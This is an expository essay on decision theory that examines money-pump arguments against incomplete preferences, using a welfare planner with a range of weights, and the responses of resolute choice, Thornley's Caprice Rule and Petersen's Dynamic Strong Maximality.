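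A planner could still be safe in practice if benefits come in lumps. Suppose that welfare changes only in whole units and that the admissible weights run from 0.49 to 0.51. A's greatest lead over B is then 0.1, while taking one unit from either group lowers A's score by at least 0.49, so every soured version of A would rank below B. Gustafsson suggests replacing the sure loss with a small chance of one. A 5 percent chance that each group loses a unit lowers A's expected score by only 0.05, so the soured A still outscores B on some admissible weights. The pump would then expose the planner only to a chance of a loss.

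### Paying to avoid a safe choice

The obvious objection to the longer tree is that the planner can refuse all four offers and keep A, without turning down anything better than A at any node. If it takes precautions, it gives something up to avoid choices it could handle well.

The planner's own weights support the complaint. Suppose the planner expects to take B− at node 4 with probability p and keep A otherwise, and compares gambles by their expected scores. At w = 1/3, accepting B at node 3 scores higher than refusing it. At w = 2/3, refusing scores higher as long as p is below 10/13, or about 77 percent. So if the planner expects to flip a fair coin at node 4, its weights leave accepting and refusing unranked, yet precaution requires it to accept. That requirement comes from the four premises, not from the planner's comparison of the two gambles.

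A planner might also have a tie-breaking rule, such as keeping what it has unless offered something better. If the planner is certain it will follow the rule, it seems to have nothing to guard against.

Gustafsson replies that the derivation of precaution does not refer to the agent's beliefs about its later choices, so certainty about those choices leaves all four premises as plausible as before. On this view, the objection seems strong because people easily confuse it with a different one, which holds that violating the tie-breaking rule at the later node would be irrational. If so, the fault can lie at that node and the derivation fails. But this would make a choice between two unranked options irrational because of a rule adopted earlier, which Decision-Tree Separability rules out. Gustafsson leaves that dispute to a separate discussion of resolute choice, where an agent carries out a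 plan because it adopted that plan.

The reply shows which premise the objector has to give up, but the verdict at node 1 is just as odd as before. A planner that is certain it would refuse every offer must still take half a unit from each group, leaving the people in those groups worse off for a protection that nobody needs.

Someone who finds this unacceptable can give up precaution and keep the gaps. But without precaution, nothing Gustafsson has said forbids the planner from moving from A to B in the short tree, and then to A−. So a planner that has gaps and respects separability must end up with a dominated outcome in the longer tree if it follows precaution, and may end up with one in the short tree if it doesn't. This is the strongest form of the case for completing the ranking, because it does not require anyone to find precaution attractive. It still depends on separability, and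 on the claim that there is something wrong with a planner whose choices can lead to a dominated outcome.

*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that money-pump conclusions of this kind depend on substantive assumptions and are not theorems. It considers one of the crucial assumptions likely false.

Gustafsson returns to the subject in *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) cites that paper and the book for the claim that incomplete preferences expose an agent to money pumps.

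### A dominance argument without a pump

Another argument against incompleteness does not depend on a series of choices. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) start from two principles about lotteries. The first is negative dominance, under which one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is a weak form of the Pareto principle for prospects, under which one lottery is better than another if it gives some people an unambiguously better prospect and everyone else an equally good one. Tarsney and colleagues argue that, with modest further assumptions, these principles rule out many forms of incompleteness.

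An example with three groups of equal size brings out the conflict. Each lottery has three equally likely outcomes:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | (0.1, 2.1, 1.1) | (1.1, 0.1, 2.1) | (2.1, 1.1, 0.1) |
| Lottery 2 | (0, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |

Every group has an equal chance of 0, 1 or 2 under lottery 2, and of 0.1, 1.1 or 2.1 under lottery 1. Lottery 1 is plainly better for every group, so it is better by the Pareto principle.

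Moving from any outcome of lottery 2 to any outcome of lottery 1 shifts one or two units from one group to another and then gives every group a tenth of a unit. If the planner allows any group to count up to twice as much as any other, it cannot rank a transfer of this kind, and the extra tenth is too small to change that. All nine pairs of outcomes are therefore unranked. Since no outcome of lottery 1 is better than any outcome of lottery 2, lottery 1 is not better than lottery 2, by negative dominance.

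A fairly natural response for a planner with a range of weights is to reject negative dominance and rank lottery 1 above lottery 2, because lottery 1's expected score is higher by a tenth of a unit at every admissible weight. The planner must then say that one lottery is better than another even though it cannot say that any result of the first is better than any result of the second. That may be acceptable, since every group would choose lottery 1 for itself. For a planner that already uses weights, the argument from negative dominance seems weaker than the money pump.

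### Settling on one weight

A planner that accepts the case against gaps can complete its ranking most directly by replacing the range of weights from 1/3 to 2/3 with a single weight. That weight should come from inside the range, because one from outside could reverse judgements the planner has already made. At w = 0.9, for instance, (11, 1) scores 10 and A scores 9.5, although the planner judged A better.

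Money-pump arguments don't help the planner choose among the remaining weights, since any of them would prevent the losses in both trees. But the choice can matter a great deal to the people affected. Suppose the planner chooses between A and B a hundred times and the benefits add up. At w = 0.49 it picks B every time, for a total of (500, 1000). At w = 0.51 it picks A every time, for a total of (1000, 500). At w = 0.5 A and B tie, so it may alternate and reach (750, 750). None of these totals dominates another, but moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses which group gets twice as much as the other.

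The middle of the range depends on which quantity the planner averages, so it needs a reason for averaging one rather than another. The midpoint of the weights is 1/2, where A and B tie. The range can also be expressed as an exchange rate, with a unit for group 1 worth between half a unit and two units for group 2. The midpoint of those rates is 1.25, which corresponds to a weight of 5/9 on group 1, and A then beats B by 7.78 to 7.22. If the planner instead averages what a unit for group 2 is worth in units for group 1, the weight on group 1 is 4/9 and B beats A.

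Whether the planner has a reason to choose a single weight depends on why it has a range of weights. If there is a correct weight and the planner is only unsure what it is, the planner can assign probabilities to the possible weights and use their mean. If both groups' welfare is measured in comparable units, impartiality between people supports a weight of 1/2. But the planner may have a range because it doubts that the units are comparable.

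The hardest case is a range that reflects disagreement among the people the planner serves, or their lack of a definite view. Thoma (2026) observes in *The precision fallacy* that the standard economic theory of choice models people as if they had precise attitudes, when their attitudes are often fuzzy. A planner that picks 1/2 for such people adds precision they did not supply, and its only defence of the figure may be that it needed one.

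Gustafsson's conclusion is about preferences, so a planner could adopt a weight as a policy for choosing while still doubting that either allocation is better. Similarly, a government department can fix a discount rate so that all its offices use the same one, without believing that the rate is uniquely correct.

Another objection is that completeness demands too much, since no finite planner could form an opinion about every possible pair of allocations. Gustafsson answers that having a preference between two options is being disposed to rank them in a certain way if one compared them. This is no less feasible than a pocket calculator's ability to add any two numbers it is given by using a small procedure, without storing the sum of every pair.

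The weighted sum is such a procedure for the planner, and choosing one number, the weight, makes it rank every pair. The reply therefore answers the worry about storage. But the planner's original rule was also a procedure, and just as easy to run. It left some pairs unranked because the planner had not chosen among the admissible weights, and more computing power would not have changed that.

### Complete rankings that still lose

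A planner reluctant to pick one weight might complete its ranking by scoring each allocation at whichever admissible weight is least favourable to it. This worst-case rule gives every allocation a single score and preserves every strict preference the planner already had. It also favours balanced allocations. In the series of a hundred choices, it scores (750, 750) at 750 and (500, 1000) at 667.

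A planner with any complete and transitive ranking will finish with an allocation it ranks at least as high as every other one it could have reached, provided it knows the whole tree, is certain of the outcomes and reasons back from the end. If the ranking also places Pareto improvements higher, none of those other allocations dominates the one it chose. The worst-case rule produces a ranking that meets these requirements.

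Scoring each allocation at its least favourable weight fails when the planner decides grants one at a time. Suppose the first choice is between (5, 0) and (2, 2), and the second is between (0, 5) and (2, 2). At their least favourable weights, (5, 0) and (0, 5) each score 5/3, while (2, 2) scores 2 at every weight. The planner picks (2, 2) twice, for a total of (4, 4), when it could have had (5, 5). This happens even though its ranking is complete, because it scores (5, 0) at one weight and (0, 5) at another. The same inconsistency caused the loss in the earlier example of two grants. With a single weight of 1/2, the planner would have chosen (5, 0) and then (0, 5).

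Foresight protects a planner who uses the worst-case rule in that example, but it may not when the planner is also uncertain about the facts. Many theories of choice apply the same rule to a range of probabilities. Elga and Gustafsson show that agents who are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they prefer bets with known odds to bets with unclear odds, are open to money pumps even when their preferences are complete.

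Suppose programme H gives everyone one unit of benefit if a fair coin lands heads. Programme U does the same if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the share of red balls lies somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A planner who judges each programme by its worst admissible probability values H at 1/2 and U at 1/3, and so prefers H.

Suppose the planner now holds a slightly soured H. Someone will tell it for free whether the coin and the ball "match" (heads with red, or tails with black), and it may then switch to U. If they match, H and U pay off in the same cases, so U is better than the soured H. If they do not match, H and U pay off in opposite cases, but each now has a worst-case probability of 1/3, so U is again better than the soured H. The planner can foresee that it will switch to U whatever it hears. Because it currently values U much less than the soured H, it will accept a second small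 penalty to avoid the information. It could have kept the soured H without this penalty by hearing the information and not switching.

Elga and Gustafsson's proof doesn't depend on these numbers or on the worst-case rule. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, that the agent disregards possibilities its evidence rules out, and that any option can be made slightly worse without falling below the options it was preferred to. They also assume that the agent takes its own later choices into account, at least at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally.

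Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality also requires showing that suitable preferences are safe from exploitation. The earlier proof about fixed weights shows this for a planner that knows what each grant will do. There is no such result for a planner that uses the worst-case rule, even though that rule ranks every pair of allocations.

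## The case for adopting a plan and keeping to it

A planner can avoid the losses in the earlier trees without completing its ranking if it stops choosing afresh at each node. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this approach resolute choice. A resolute planner compares whole plans at the outset, adopts one that it doesn't rank below any other, and follows that plan at later nodes because it adopted it.

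McClennen (1990), in *Connections*, presents resolute choice as the solution to a narrow problem, which is that agents who do not evaluate options in line with expected utility theory tend to abandon their own plans halfway. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he later summed up resolute choice as rational agents' capacity to coordinate with their own future selves.

### Three ways of choosing over time

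A naive planner also begins by comparing whole plans, and it aims for an outcome that is maximal among those it can reach. But it repeats the comparison at every node and never considers whether it will complete the plan it has started. In the short tree, where the planner may switch from A to B and then from B to A−, it may start by aiming for B. By node 2, A is no longer available, so A− has become maximal and the planner may choose it.

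A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices and takes them into account now. A gap in its ranking makes prediction difficult, because the planner might choose either option at node 2. If it follows Gustafsson's precaution principle, it keeps A to avoid risking A−.

A resolute planner may plan to keep A, or to switch to B and stop there. It will not adopt the plan that ends at A−, because keeping A is better.

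The three planners can end up with the following allocations:

| Tree | Naive | Sophisticated, with precaution | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tree | A, B or A− | A | A or B |
| Four offers | A, B or B− | A− | A or B |
| Hammond's two menus | A, B, A− or B− | A, B, A− or B− | A or B |

Foresight doesn't help in Hammond's tree, where both menus contain a soured allocation. A resolute planner enters the menu of A− and B to take B, or the menu of A and B− to take A.

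Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains the differences with three conditions that McClennen formulated:

- **Dynamic consistency:** a plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable at every later node.
- **Normal and extensive form coincidence:** an agent plans for the same outcome whether it needs one choice or several to get there.
- **Separability:** the principle from Gustafsson's argument that only the options still open matter, applied here to the rest of a plan.

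Naive planners violate the first condition, sophisticated planners the second and resolute planners the third. Verbeek compares the three using an agent whose preference between its best and worst outcomes reverses once the middle one is no longer available. A naive agent ends up with the outcome it originally ranked worst, a sophisticated agent settles for the middle one, and a resolute agent gets the best.

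McClennen thinks such results favour giving up separability. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he adds that a sophisticated agent will sometimes pay an entrepreneur a modest fee to act for it, although it would do better in every outcome by acting for itself.

David Velleman, whose objection Verbeek discusses, argues that success may justify choosing one plan over another but cannot justify a procedure for choosing plans, because anyone who picks a procedure for its results already relies on a standard of rational choice, which is what is in dispute. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure to be rational, and that each of the three procedures can be acceptable in some circumstances.

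Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the usual case for resisting temptation fails if success is judged by the agent's preferences over outcomes. This is a serious problem when those preferences change along the way, because whether the agent does better then depends on which preferences we use. It matters less for our planner, which ranks A above A− at every node of the tree.

### Why gaps make resoluteness easier

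Resolute choice is seen as demanding because its defenders often apply it to agents that want to abandon their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, which will already be in your account when the time comes to drink. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that if you did well to adopt the plan to drink the toxin, you should drink it.

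An agent with cyclic preferences faces a similar demand. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it plans to keep A, it may have to turn down C even though it prefers C to A.

A planner whose only difficulty is gaps in its ranking never has to choose against a strict preference to keep to a plan. Suppose it adopts a plan whose outcome is maximal, meaning that no outcome it could reach is better. As it moves through the tree, it can only lose access to outcomes, so none of those remaining can be better than the planned one. This is why a planner facing the four offers can keep A without violating a strict preference.

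The planner must plan for an outcome that is maximal in its own ranking, not merely one that avoids Pareto dominance. The planner prefers A to (11, 1), even though A does not Pareto-dominate it. If it planned for (11, 1) and could still reach A at a later node, it would have to act against that preference to keep to the plan.

The argument also covers chance events if the planner has definite probabilities and compares plans by their expected scores at each admissible weight. Suppose a different continuation scored higher at every admissible weight from some node the planner had a chance of reaching. Switching to it would have raised the whole plan's expected score at every such weight, so the original plan was not maximal. Sami Petersen has proved theorems along these lines about agents with gaps in their rankings.

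Gustafsson calls this mild form of resoluteness the Conservative Approach and attributes it to Wlodek Rabinowicz. An agent that follows it keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate, so it would not drink Kavka's toxin. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) defends a wider view called wise choice, which combines foresight with the possibility that adopting a plan changes an agent's preferences. To do so, he gives up both separability and the assumption that a decision tree reduces to a single choice among plans.

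John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure as the short tree. Abraham cannot rank obeying God against saving his son Isaac. He sets out to sacrifice Isaac and then, at the foot of the mountain, considers turning back. Turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged Isaac's trust in him, but he still cannot rank it against the sacrifice. A conservative Abraham would either stay at home or go through with the sacrifice. Most readers will want him to turn back, though perhaps because they do not believe the two options were ever unranked.

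Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally support the idea that an agent can avoid exploitation without a standard ranking. They show that an agent whose behaviour satisfies none of the usual consistency assumptions can still be invulnerable to money pumps and take full advantage of favourable opportunities.

### Why a planner should care what it decided earlier

A planner at node 2 may wonder why its decision at node 1 should matter now. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how a plan could bind the agent that adopted it and rejects them all.

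On the simplest account, the agent follows the plan even though it prefers not to. Gustafsson replies that an agent's preferences already take account of everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational. A planner with gaps in its ranking can accept this, since keeping to the plan never requires it to act against a strict preference.

On another account, adopting a plan changes the planner's preferences so that it wants to do what it planned. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the main point, because if the planner has to change its preferences to escape a money pump, there was something wrong with the original ones. A defender can answer that the change may be small and temporary. The planner might rank B above A− only within one decision tree, which would reverse none of its earlier judgements and leave the other gaps in its ranking unfilled. Thoma allows such temporary changes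 by judging agents against their more basic desires instead of their preferences over outcomes.

A plan might also bind the agent by making it impossible to deviate. Gustafsson objects that people who have made a plan can usually still break it. If they can bind themselves, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast, then binding is an extra option that belongs in the tree, and it may bring a loss of its own. Governments can bind themselves with statutes and long contracts, among other means. Suppose that a contract guarantees A but leaves each group with 0.2 of a unit less. The result, (9.8, 4.8), is better than A− but worse than A. If the contract left each group with over half a unit less, the planner would do better to accept A−.

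McClennen has also suggested that an agent may have a second-order preference for steadfastness, a preference about which of its preferences to act on. Gustafsson answers that anything the agent cares about, including steadfastness, belongs in its overall preferences from the start. This leads to an account in which outcomes include whether the agent kept its plan, so at node 2 the planner would choose between "B, having kept the plan" and "A−, having broken it", and could prefer the first. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it no longer hold, and compares this to honouring a sunk cost.

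An example from the economist Mark Machina suggests a partial reply. A mother has one treat that she cannot divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers that Abigail have the treat. Gustafsson accepts that preference but explains it by a difference between the outcomes, because Benjamin would now be getting the treat unfairly. A planner can give the same explanation if it chose between two groups by lottery, or if people have relied on its announced plan. Its reason to keep to the plan then concerns those people and not the plan itself. But it will not have this reason in every decision tree.

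That leaves the Conservative Approach. Suppose the planner has adopted a plan to refuse all four offers and reaches node 4, where it can keep A or take B−. Its only reason for not planning to take B− was that it could have had B instead. B is no longer available, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking B−.

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that there is a general rational pressure to keep to a plan unless there is a problem with it, because people who constantly reopened their decisions would lose the benefits of planning. There is no problem with the planner's plan at node 4, since B− is not better than A, so the planner has a good reason to be an agent that keeps to its plans. Whether one departure would be irrational is harder to say, because the benefits come from the general habit of keeping to plans.

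Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz may not be claiming that such a departure is irrational, only that it is rational for agents to expect themselves to keep to their plans. If that expectation is correct, it is enough for the people affected, because a planner that reliably keeps to its plan ends at A or B whether or not departing from it would be irrational.

### Chang on commitment

Ruth Chang's work on parity gives a reason to keep to a plan, which the Conservative Approach does not. Chang holds that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them, and that this commitment creates a new reason in its favour. Drifting into an option creates no such reason, and a commitment cannot override a choice that the person's other reasons already settle.

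If this is right, a planner that commits to B has a reason at node 2 to prefer B to A−, and Gustafsson is wrong that an earlier decision cannot provide one. The view's limits are not a problem for the planner, which needs such a reason only where its ranking does not order the options. But the view does not help if A and B are incomparable rather than on a par.

The idea that commitment creates a reason is more natural for people choosing how to live than for a planner dividing benefits among others. Someone who commits to a career as a clarinettist makes it part of who they are. If the planner commits to B, group 1 gets only 5 instead of the 9.5 it would get under A−, and its members may reasonably ask why the planner's act of will should count against them. The planner could answer that it has to settle the matter somehow, and that either choice would disappoint one of the groups. That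 answer justifies choosing without a ranking, but it does not show that commitment creates a reason.

### Computing a plan

Decision analysts usually solve a decision tree by working back from the last nodes and replacing each node with its best result. This procedure, called dynamic programming, relies on separability, the assumption that the best continuation from a node does not depend on the rest of the tree.

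A resolute planner cannot assume this. In Hammond's tree, both allocations in each menu are maximal within that menu. If the planner settles each menu in advance by tossing a coin, it has a one in four chance of leaving itself only A− and B−. To be safe, it must keep every maximal continuation and compare them all at the start.

Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) addresses the same difficulty for agents that dislike unclear odds. In its example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent could plan to bet on black if a coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. But it foresees that after the toss it will prefer to bet on red, so it takes another bet that pays slightly less than the plan whatever happens.

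Jaffray's solution starts by assigning a positive weight to each state of the world and finding the strategy with the highest weighted sum of payoffs. Ordinary backward calculation works for weighted sums, and the resulting strategy is always undominated. Repeating this with other weights produces a shortlist. Our planner can do the same with its weights on people. In the earlier example of two grants, three weights from its range are enough to shortlist every total except the dominated one, (2, 2).

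The agent's later selves must then cooperate to some degree. In the least demanding version, which Jaffray calls justifiable choice, each self promises to take only steps that some undominated strategy would lead to. This prevents money pumps and stops the agent from paying to avoid information, but Jaffray shows that the resulting strategy can still be dominated.

A variant of the two grants shows how this can happen. Suppose the planner will make only one grant, and a coin decides which. The planner chooses between (3, 0) and (0, 2) if the coin lands heads, and between (2, 0) and (0, 3) if it lands tails. Choosing (0, 2) after heads is part of an undominated plan that always favours group 2, and choosing (2, 0) after tails is part of another that always favours group 1. A planner that combines these two choices gives each group an expected benefit of 1, whereas the opposite choices would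 have given each group 1.5.

Jaffray's stronger version prevents such mixtures. The agent still works backward, but at each node it considers only continuations that belong, as a whole, to a single strategy on the shortlist. It picks the one it likes best, so its preferences still influence the result.

Jaffray doubts that later selves would accept a sacrifice of any size for this purpose, so he also describes a limited version in which each self accepts a continuation only if it is worse than the best enforceable one by no more than a fixed amount. This version can fail because, for every candidate plan, there may be at least one self that rejects it. A planner with gaps in its ranking, fixed weights and a maximal plan doesn't need this allowance, because none of its later selves will strictly prefer to deviate.

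### Large trees, successors and surprises

The number of plans grows quickly with the number of choices. Twenty choices between two options produce 1,048,576 possible plans. If a coin toss after each choice determines which choice comes next, a plan must cover every result, so five rounds allow more than two billion plans. Jaffray warns that comparing all strategies directly may be unmanageable even in medium-sized problems. A shortlist built from a few weights avoids most of this work but may leave out some undominated plans.

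Another difficulty is that the planner at node 2 may be someone else. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* reports McClennen's view that a later self has an incentive to cooperate when resolute choice is the best outcome for the earlier and later selves together. Jaffray adds that successive selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. Successive officials may have no interests in common, and they may be able to hide their intentions.

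Suppose the first official plans to switch to B and stop there, but the next one puts a weight of 0.6 on group 1. At that weight A− scores 7.5 and B scores 7, so the successor will take A−. The successor also has little reason to become more dependable, because a first official who expects the plan to fail will keep A, which the successor prefers to both, with a score of 8. A statute might bind the successor, but enforcing it takes resources. McClennen suggests that rational agents could coordinate by following shared rules more than standard theory allows, without spending resources on enforcement.

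Finally, a plan covers only the choices that the planner foresaw. Verbeek points out that dynamic consistency is a reasonable demand only if no unforeseen information arrives. Sometimes a simple policy is enough to handle the unforeseen choices. If the planner has switched to B and is unexpectedly offered A−, it can keep B unless the new offer is strictly better.

When grants add up, there may be no existing allocation to keep. A planner that expects to make only one grant may choose (0, 2) over (3, 0). If money for a second grant then becomes available and the planner must choose between (2, 0) and (0, 3), its original plan does not cover the choice and its ranking permits either. Its only reason to avoid (2, 0) is that it earlier passed up (3, 0).

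## The case for tracking forgone allocations

A planner that passed up (3, 0) can take that into account later if it keeps a record of the allocations it has turned down. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The planner can follow this policy without a plan or a complete ranking, using only its record and the strict preferences it already has.

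### Remembering what the planner turned down

In the short tree, Thornley's policy lets the planner switch from A = (10, 5) to B = (5, 10). But once the planner has given up A, it may not take A− = (9.5, 4.5), which is worse than A at every admissible weight, so it stops at B. The precaution principle prevents the same loss one step earlier by making the planner refuse B, so it leaves the planner less freedom than Thornley's policy does.

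Tracking forgone allocations also stops the long decline, in which the planner moved from (10, 5) to (5, 0) in twenty permitted switches. A planner with a record makes at most one of those switches, because after it moves to (5, 10), every further offer in the chain is worse than either A or B.

When the planner can always keep what it has, it can follow the policy without foresight. Suppose that nothing on its record is better than what it now holds, and that a new offer arrives. If something on the record is better than the offer, the planner refuses. The refused offer cannot be an improvement on its current allocation, because then something on the record would also be better than that allocation. If nothing on the record is better than the offer, the planner follows its ranking. Either way, it ends up with an allocation that is not worse than anything it has held or turned down. The record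 can also be short, since a planner that has turned down both A and A− need only remember A.

Foresight matters when the planner cannot keep what it has. Suppose it gives up A for a menu it has not seen, and the menu contains only A− and A−− = (9, 4). The policy then forbids both options. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent knows the decision tree, can reason backward from the end, and has transitive strict preferences.

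On these assumptions, the policy never makes the planner act against a strict preference. Suppose the planner gave up A to reach a choice between X and Y. It would not have done this if both were worse than A. If X is worse than A, the policy requires Y. The planner cannot prefer X to Y, because then Y would also be worse than A, and the planner would not have given up A.

The policy also changes the result of Gustafsson's tree of four offers, in which a cautious planner had to accept A− at the start:

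- At node 4 the planner has already refused B, so it may not take B− = (4.5, 9.5). It keeps A.
- At node 3 it may take B or go on and keep A.
- At node 2 it has already refused A−, so it may not take A−−.
- At node 1 it has turned nothing down, so its record does not rule out A−.

A planner that looks ahead will refuse A− anyway. Refusing leads only to A or B, because the policy has removed both of the soured outcomes that might have followed. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better. Precautionary backward induction, which made the planner accept A− before, now makes it refuse.

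This protection requires giving up separability. At node 4 the planner avoids B− only because of an allocation it can no longer have, which Gustafsson would call a sunk cost.

### Switching only to something better

A simpler policy, which needs no record, is for the planner to keep what it has unless an offer is strictly better. John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, suggested this rule for agents with gaps in their preferences. It resembles the status-quo maintenance that the economist Michael Mandler and the philosopher Toby Handfield discuss. A planner that follows the rule keeps A in the short tree and refuses all four offers in the longer one.

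The planner's choices can look irrational. It keeps A− when offered B, keeps B when offered A, and switches from A− to A when offered A. An observer who took each choice to reveal a preference would conclude that the planner prefers A− to B, B to A, and A to A−, which is a cycle.

But nobody can lead the planner around this cycle. Moving it from A to A− by way of B would require it to give up A for B, which it refuses to do. Mandler (2005) shows that choices can look intransitive in this way even though the sequence they form never ends in a dominated outcome. The apparent cycle comes from combining choices that the planner made from different starting points.

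This guarantee covers every allocation the planner has held or been offered directly. If the planner refused an offer, that offer was not better than what it held at the time, and everything it has held since is at least as good as that earlier holding. The guarantee does not cover allocations the planner could have reached only through others.

Suppose the planner holds A and can switch to B, and from B to A+ = (10.5, 5.5). B is not better than A, so the planner refuses the first switch and never gets the chance to make the second. Each group ends up with half a unit less than it could have had.

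The missed gain can be much larger. If the long decline is reversed, the planner starts at (5, 0) and can reach each allocation only from the one before. It can move to (0.5, 5.5), then to (5.5, 0.5), and so on up to (5, 10) and (10, 5). The planner cannot rank the two allocations in any step, so if it switches only to something better, it never takes the first step. It stays at (5, 0), where group 1 has half of what it would have had at (10, 5) and group 2 has nothing.

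The rule also gives a great deal of weight to the planner's starting point. The planner keeps whichever of A or B it starts with, so the group that is ahead at the beginning stays ahead. This may be harmless for a person choosing between two careers, but a planner would have to explain to the other group why an accident of history should settle the matter when its own ranking does not.

### Looking ahead as well as back

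Tracking forgone allocations does not help a planner that holds A and could reach A+ through B. At node 1 it has not turned anything down, so Thornley's policy allows it to keep A. To avoid missing A+, it also needs a policy of not settling for an option when it will be able to reach a better one.

Thornley combines the two in what he calls the Caprice Rule. Stated for the planner, it has two parts:

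1. Do not follow a series of choices that ends in X if another available series ends in Y, where Y scores at least as high as X at every admissible weight and higher at one or more of them.
2. Choose arbitrarily among the series that remain.

In the tree with A+, the rule excludes keeping A. The planner must switch to B, although B is not better than A, and may then stay there or go on to A+. In the short tree, the rule excludes A−, and the planner may end at A or B.

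The Caprice Rule is slightly stricter than the planner's ranking. Under the rule, one allocation can be better than another even if they tie at some weights, as A and (8, 9) do at w = 2/3. A planner that follows the rule will not choose A when (8, 9) is available.

Thornley took the name Caprice from a rule that Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Weatherson argues that every earlier attempt to extend standard decision theory to such agents is incoherent, and he offers a more modest alternative. *Decision making under indeterminacy* discusses Caprice alongside a rule called Randomize. Both rules connect an indeterminate state of mind to action, and they help explain how someone could respond differently to the same indeterminate choice on different occasions.

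A planner can apply the Caprice Rule only to offers it knows about, and a real planner often does not know what will come next. Thornley's answer is to treat an uncertain offer as part of a gamble. Suppose that after switching to B the planner has probability q of receiving the offer of A+, and that it would accept. Switching to B is then worth this much, on average, to the two groups:

(5 + 5.5q, 10 − 4.5q)

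If q is one half, switching gives each group an expected 7.75. Compared with A, group 1 loses 2.25 and group 2 gains 2.75, so switching and A are unranked and the planner may choose either. If q is above 10/13, or about 77 percent, switching scores higher than A at every admissible weight, so the rule requires it.

If the planner keeps A at q = 1/2 and would in fact have received the offer, each group ends up with less than it could have had, but the planner has not broken the rule. A complete ranking would not prevent this kind of loss. A planner with a single weight of 1/2 counts A and B as tied, so if it does not know that A+ might follow, it too may keep A and regret it.

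### Strong maximality

Thornley argues for his rules mainly with small decision trees. The most general results come from Sami Petersen's 2023 article *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which responds to an argument by Wentworth and David Lorell that gaps in agents' preferences lead them to pursue dominated strategies. Petersen assumes only that preferences are Suzumura consistent, which is weaker than assuming they are transitive. Suzumura consistency means that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last option cannot be better than the first.

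The philosopher Richard Bradley gives a reason for preferring the weaker condition. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, describes a teacher who knows three students' scores only as ranges:

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann is ahead of Bob in maths and level with him in English, so she ranks above him. Bob and Carol are each ahead in one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked.

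Transitivity would require the teacher to put Ann above Carol, since Ann is above Bob and Bob is level with Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may draw this conclusion but does not have to. Suzumura consistency requires only that the teacher not put Carol above Ann or level with her. Either judgement would create a cycle, with Bob level with Carol, Carol at least level with Ann, and Ann above Bob. A ranking can be extended to a complete and transitive one if and only if it is Suzumura consistent.

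The Maximization Rule lets the teacher give a prize to either Ann or Carol, because nobody ranks above either of them. This is odd, since Carol is level with Bob, who cannot win because Ann ranks above him. Bradley therefore proposes strong maximality. The teacher first removes everyone who ranks below someone else, then everyone who is level with a person already removed, and so on until there is nobody left to remove. This removes Bob and then Carol, leaving only Ann. Bradley proves that this procedure always leaves at least one option from a finite set if and only if the ranking is Suzumura consistent.

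Our planner doesn't need the extra step because its ranking is transitive, and Bradley proves that strong maximality permits the same options as the Maximization Rule for transitive rankings. Strong maximality matters for planners that judge more like the teacher, such as by calling two allocations equal whenever each is clearly better for a different group.

Neither Suzumura consistency nor strong maximality stops the planner from going from A to B to A−, so Petersen adds a memory.

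### Petersen's six propositions

Petersen calls the new rule Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan is permissible at a node if it meets two conditions:

- It is strongly maximal among the plans still open at that node.
- No acceptable plan was better than it at an earlier point.

The second condition only breaks ties among plans that the planner's current preferences already allow, so the planner never has to choose against a strict preference. In the short tree, a planner that has moved to B finds both B and A− strongly maximal. It rejects A− because it could have kept A, which is better.

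Petersen says that an agent is unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it. It is opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, which means that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves six propositions about naive and sophisticated agents:

| | How the agent chooses | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One step at a time, by strong maximality | Certainty | No forcing pump works |
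| 2 | Naively, by the new rule | Certainty | Reaches any strongly maximal outcome and no other |
| 3 | Naively, by the new rule | Chance events that do not depend on later plans | Acceptable plans stay acceptable, and no others become so |
| 4 | With foresight, by strong maximality alone | Certainty | May still take a sure loss |
| 5 | With foresight, by the new rule | Certainty | Reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
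| 6 | With foresight, by the new rule | Chance events of any kind | As in 3 |

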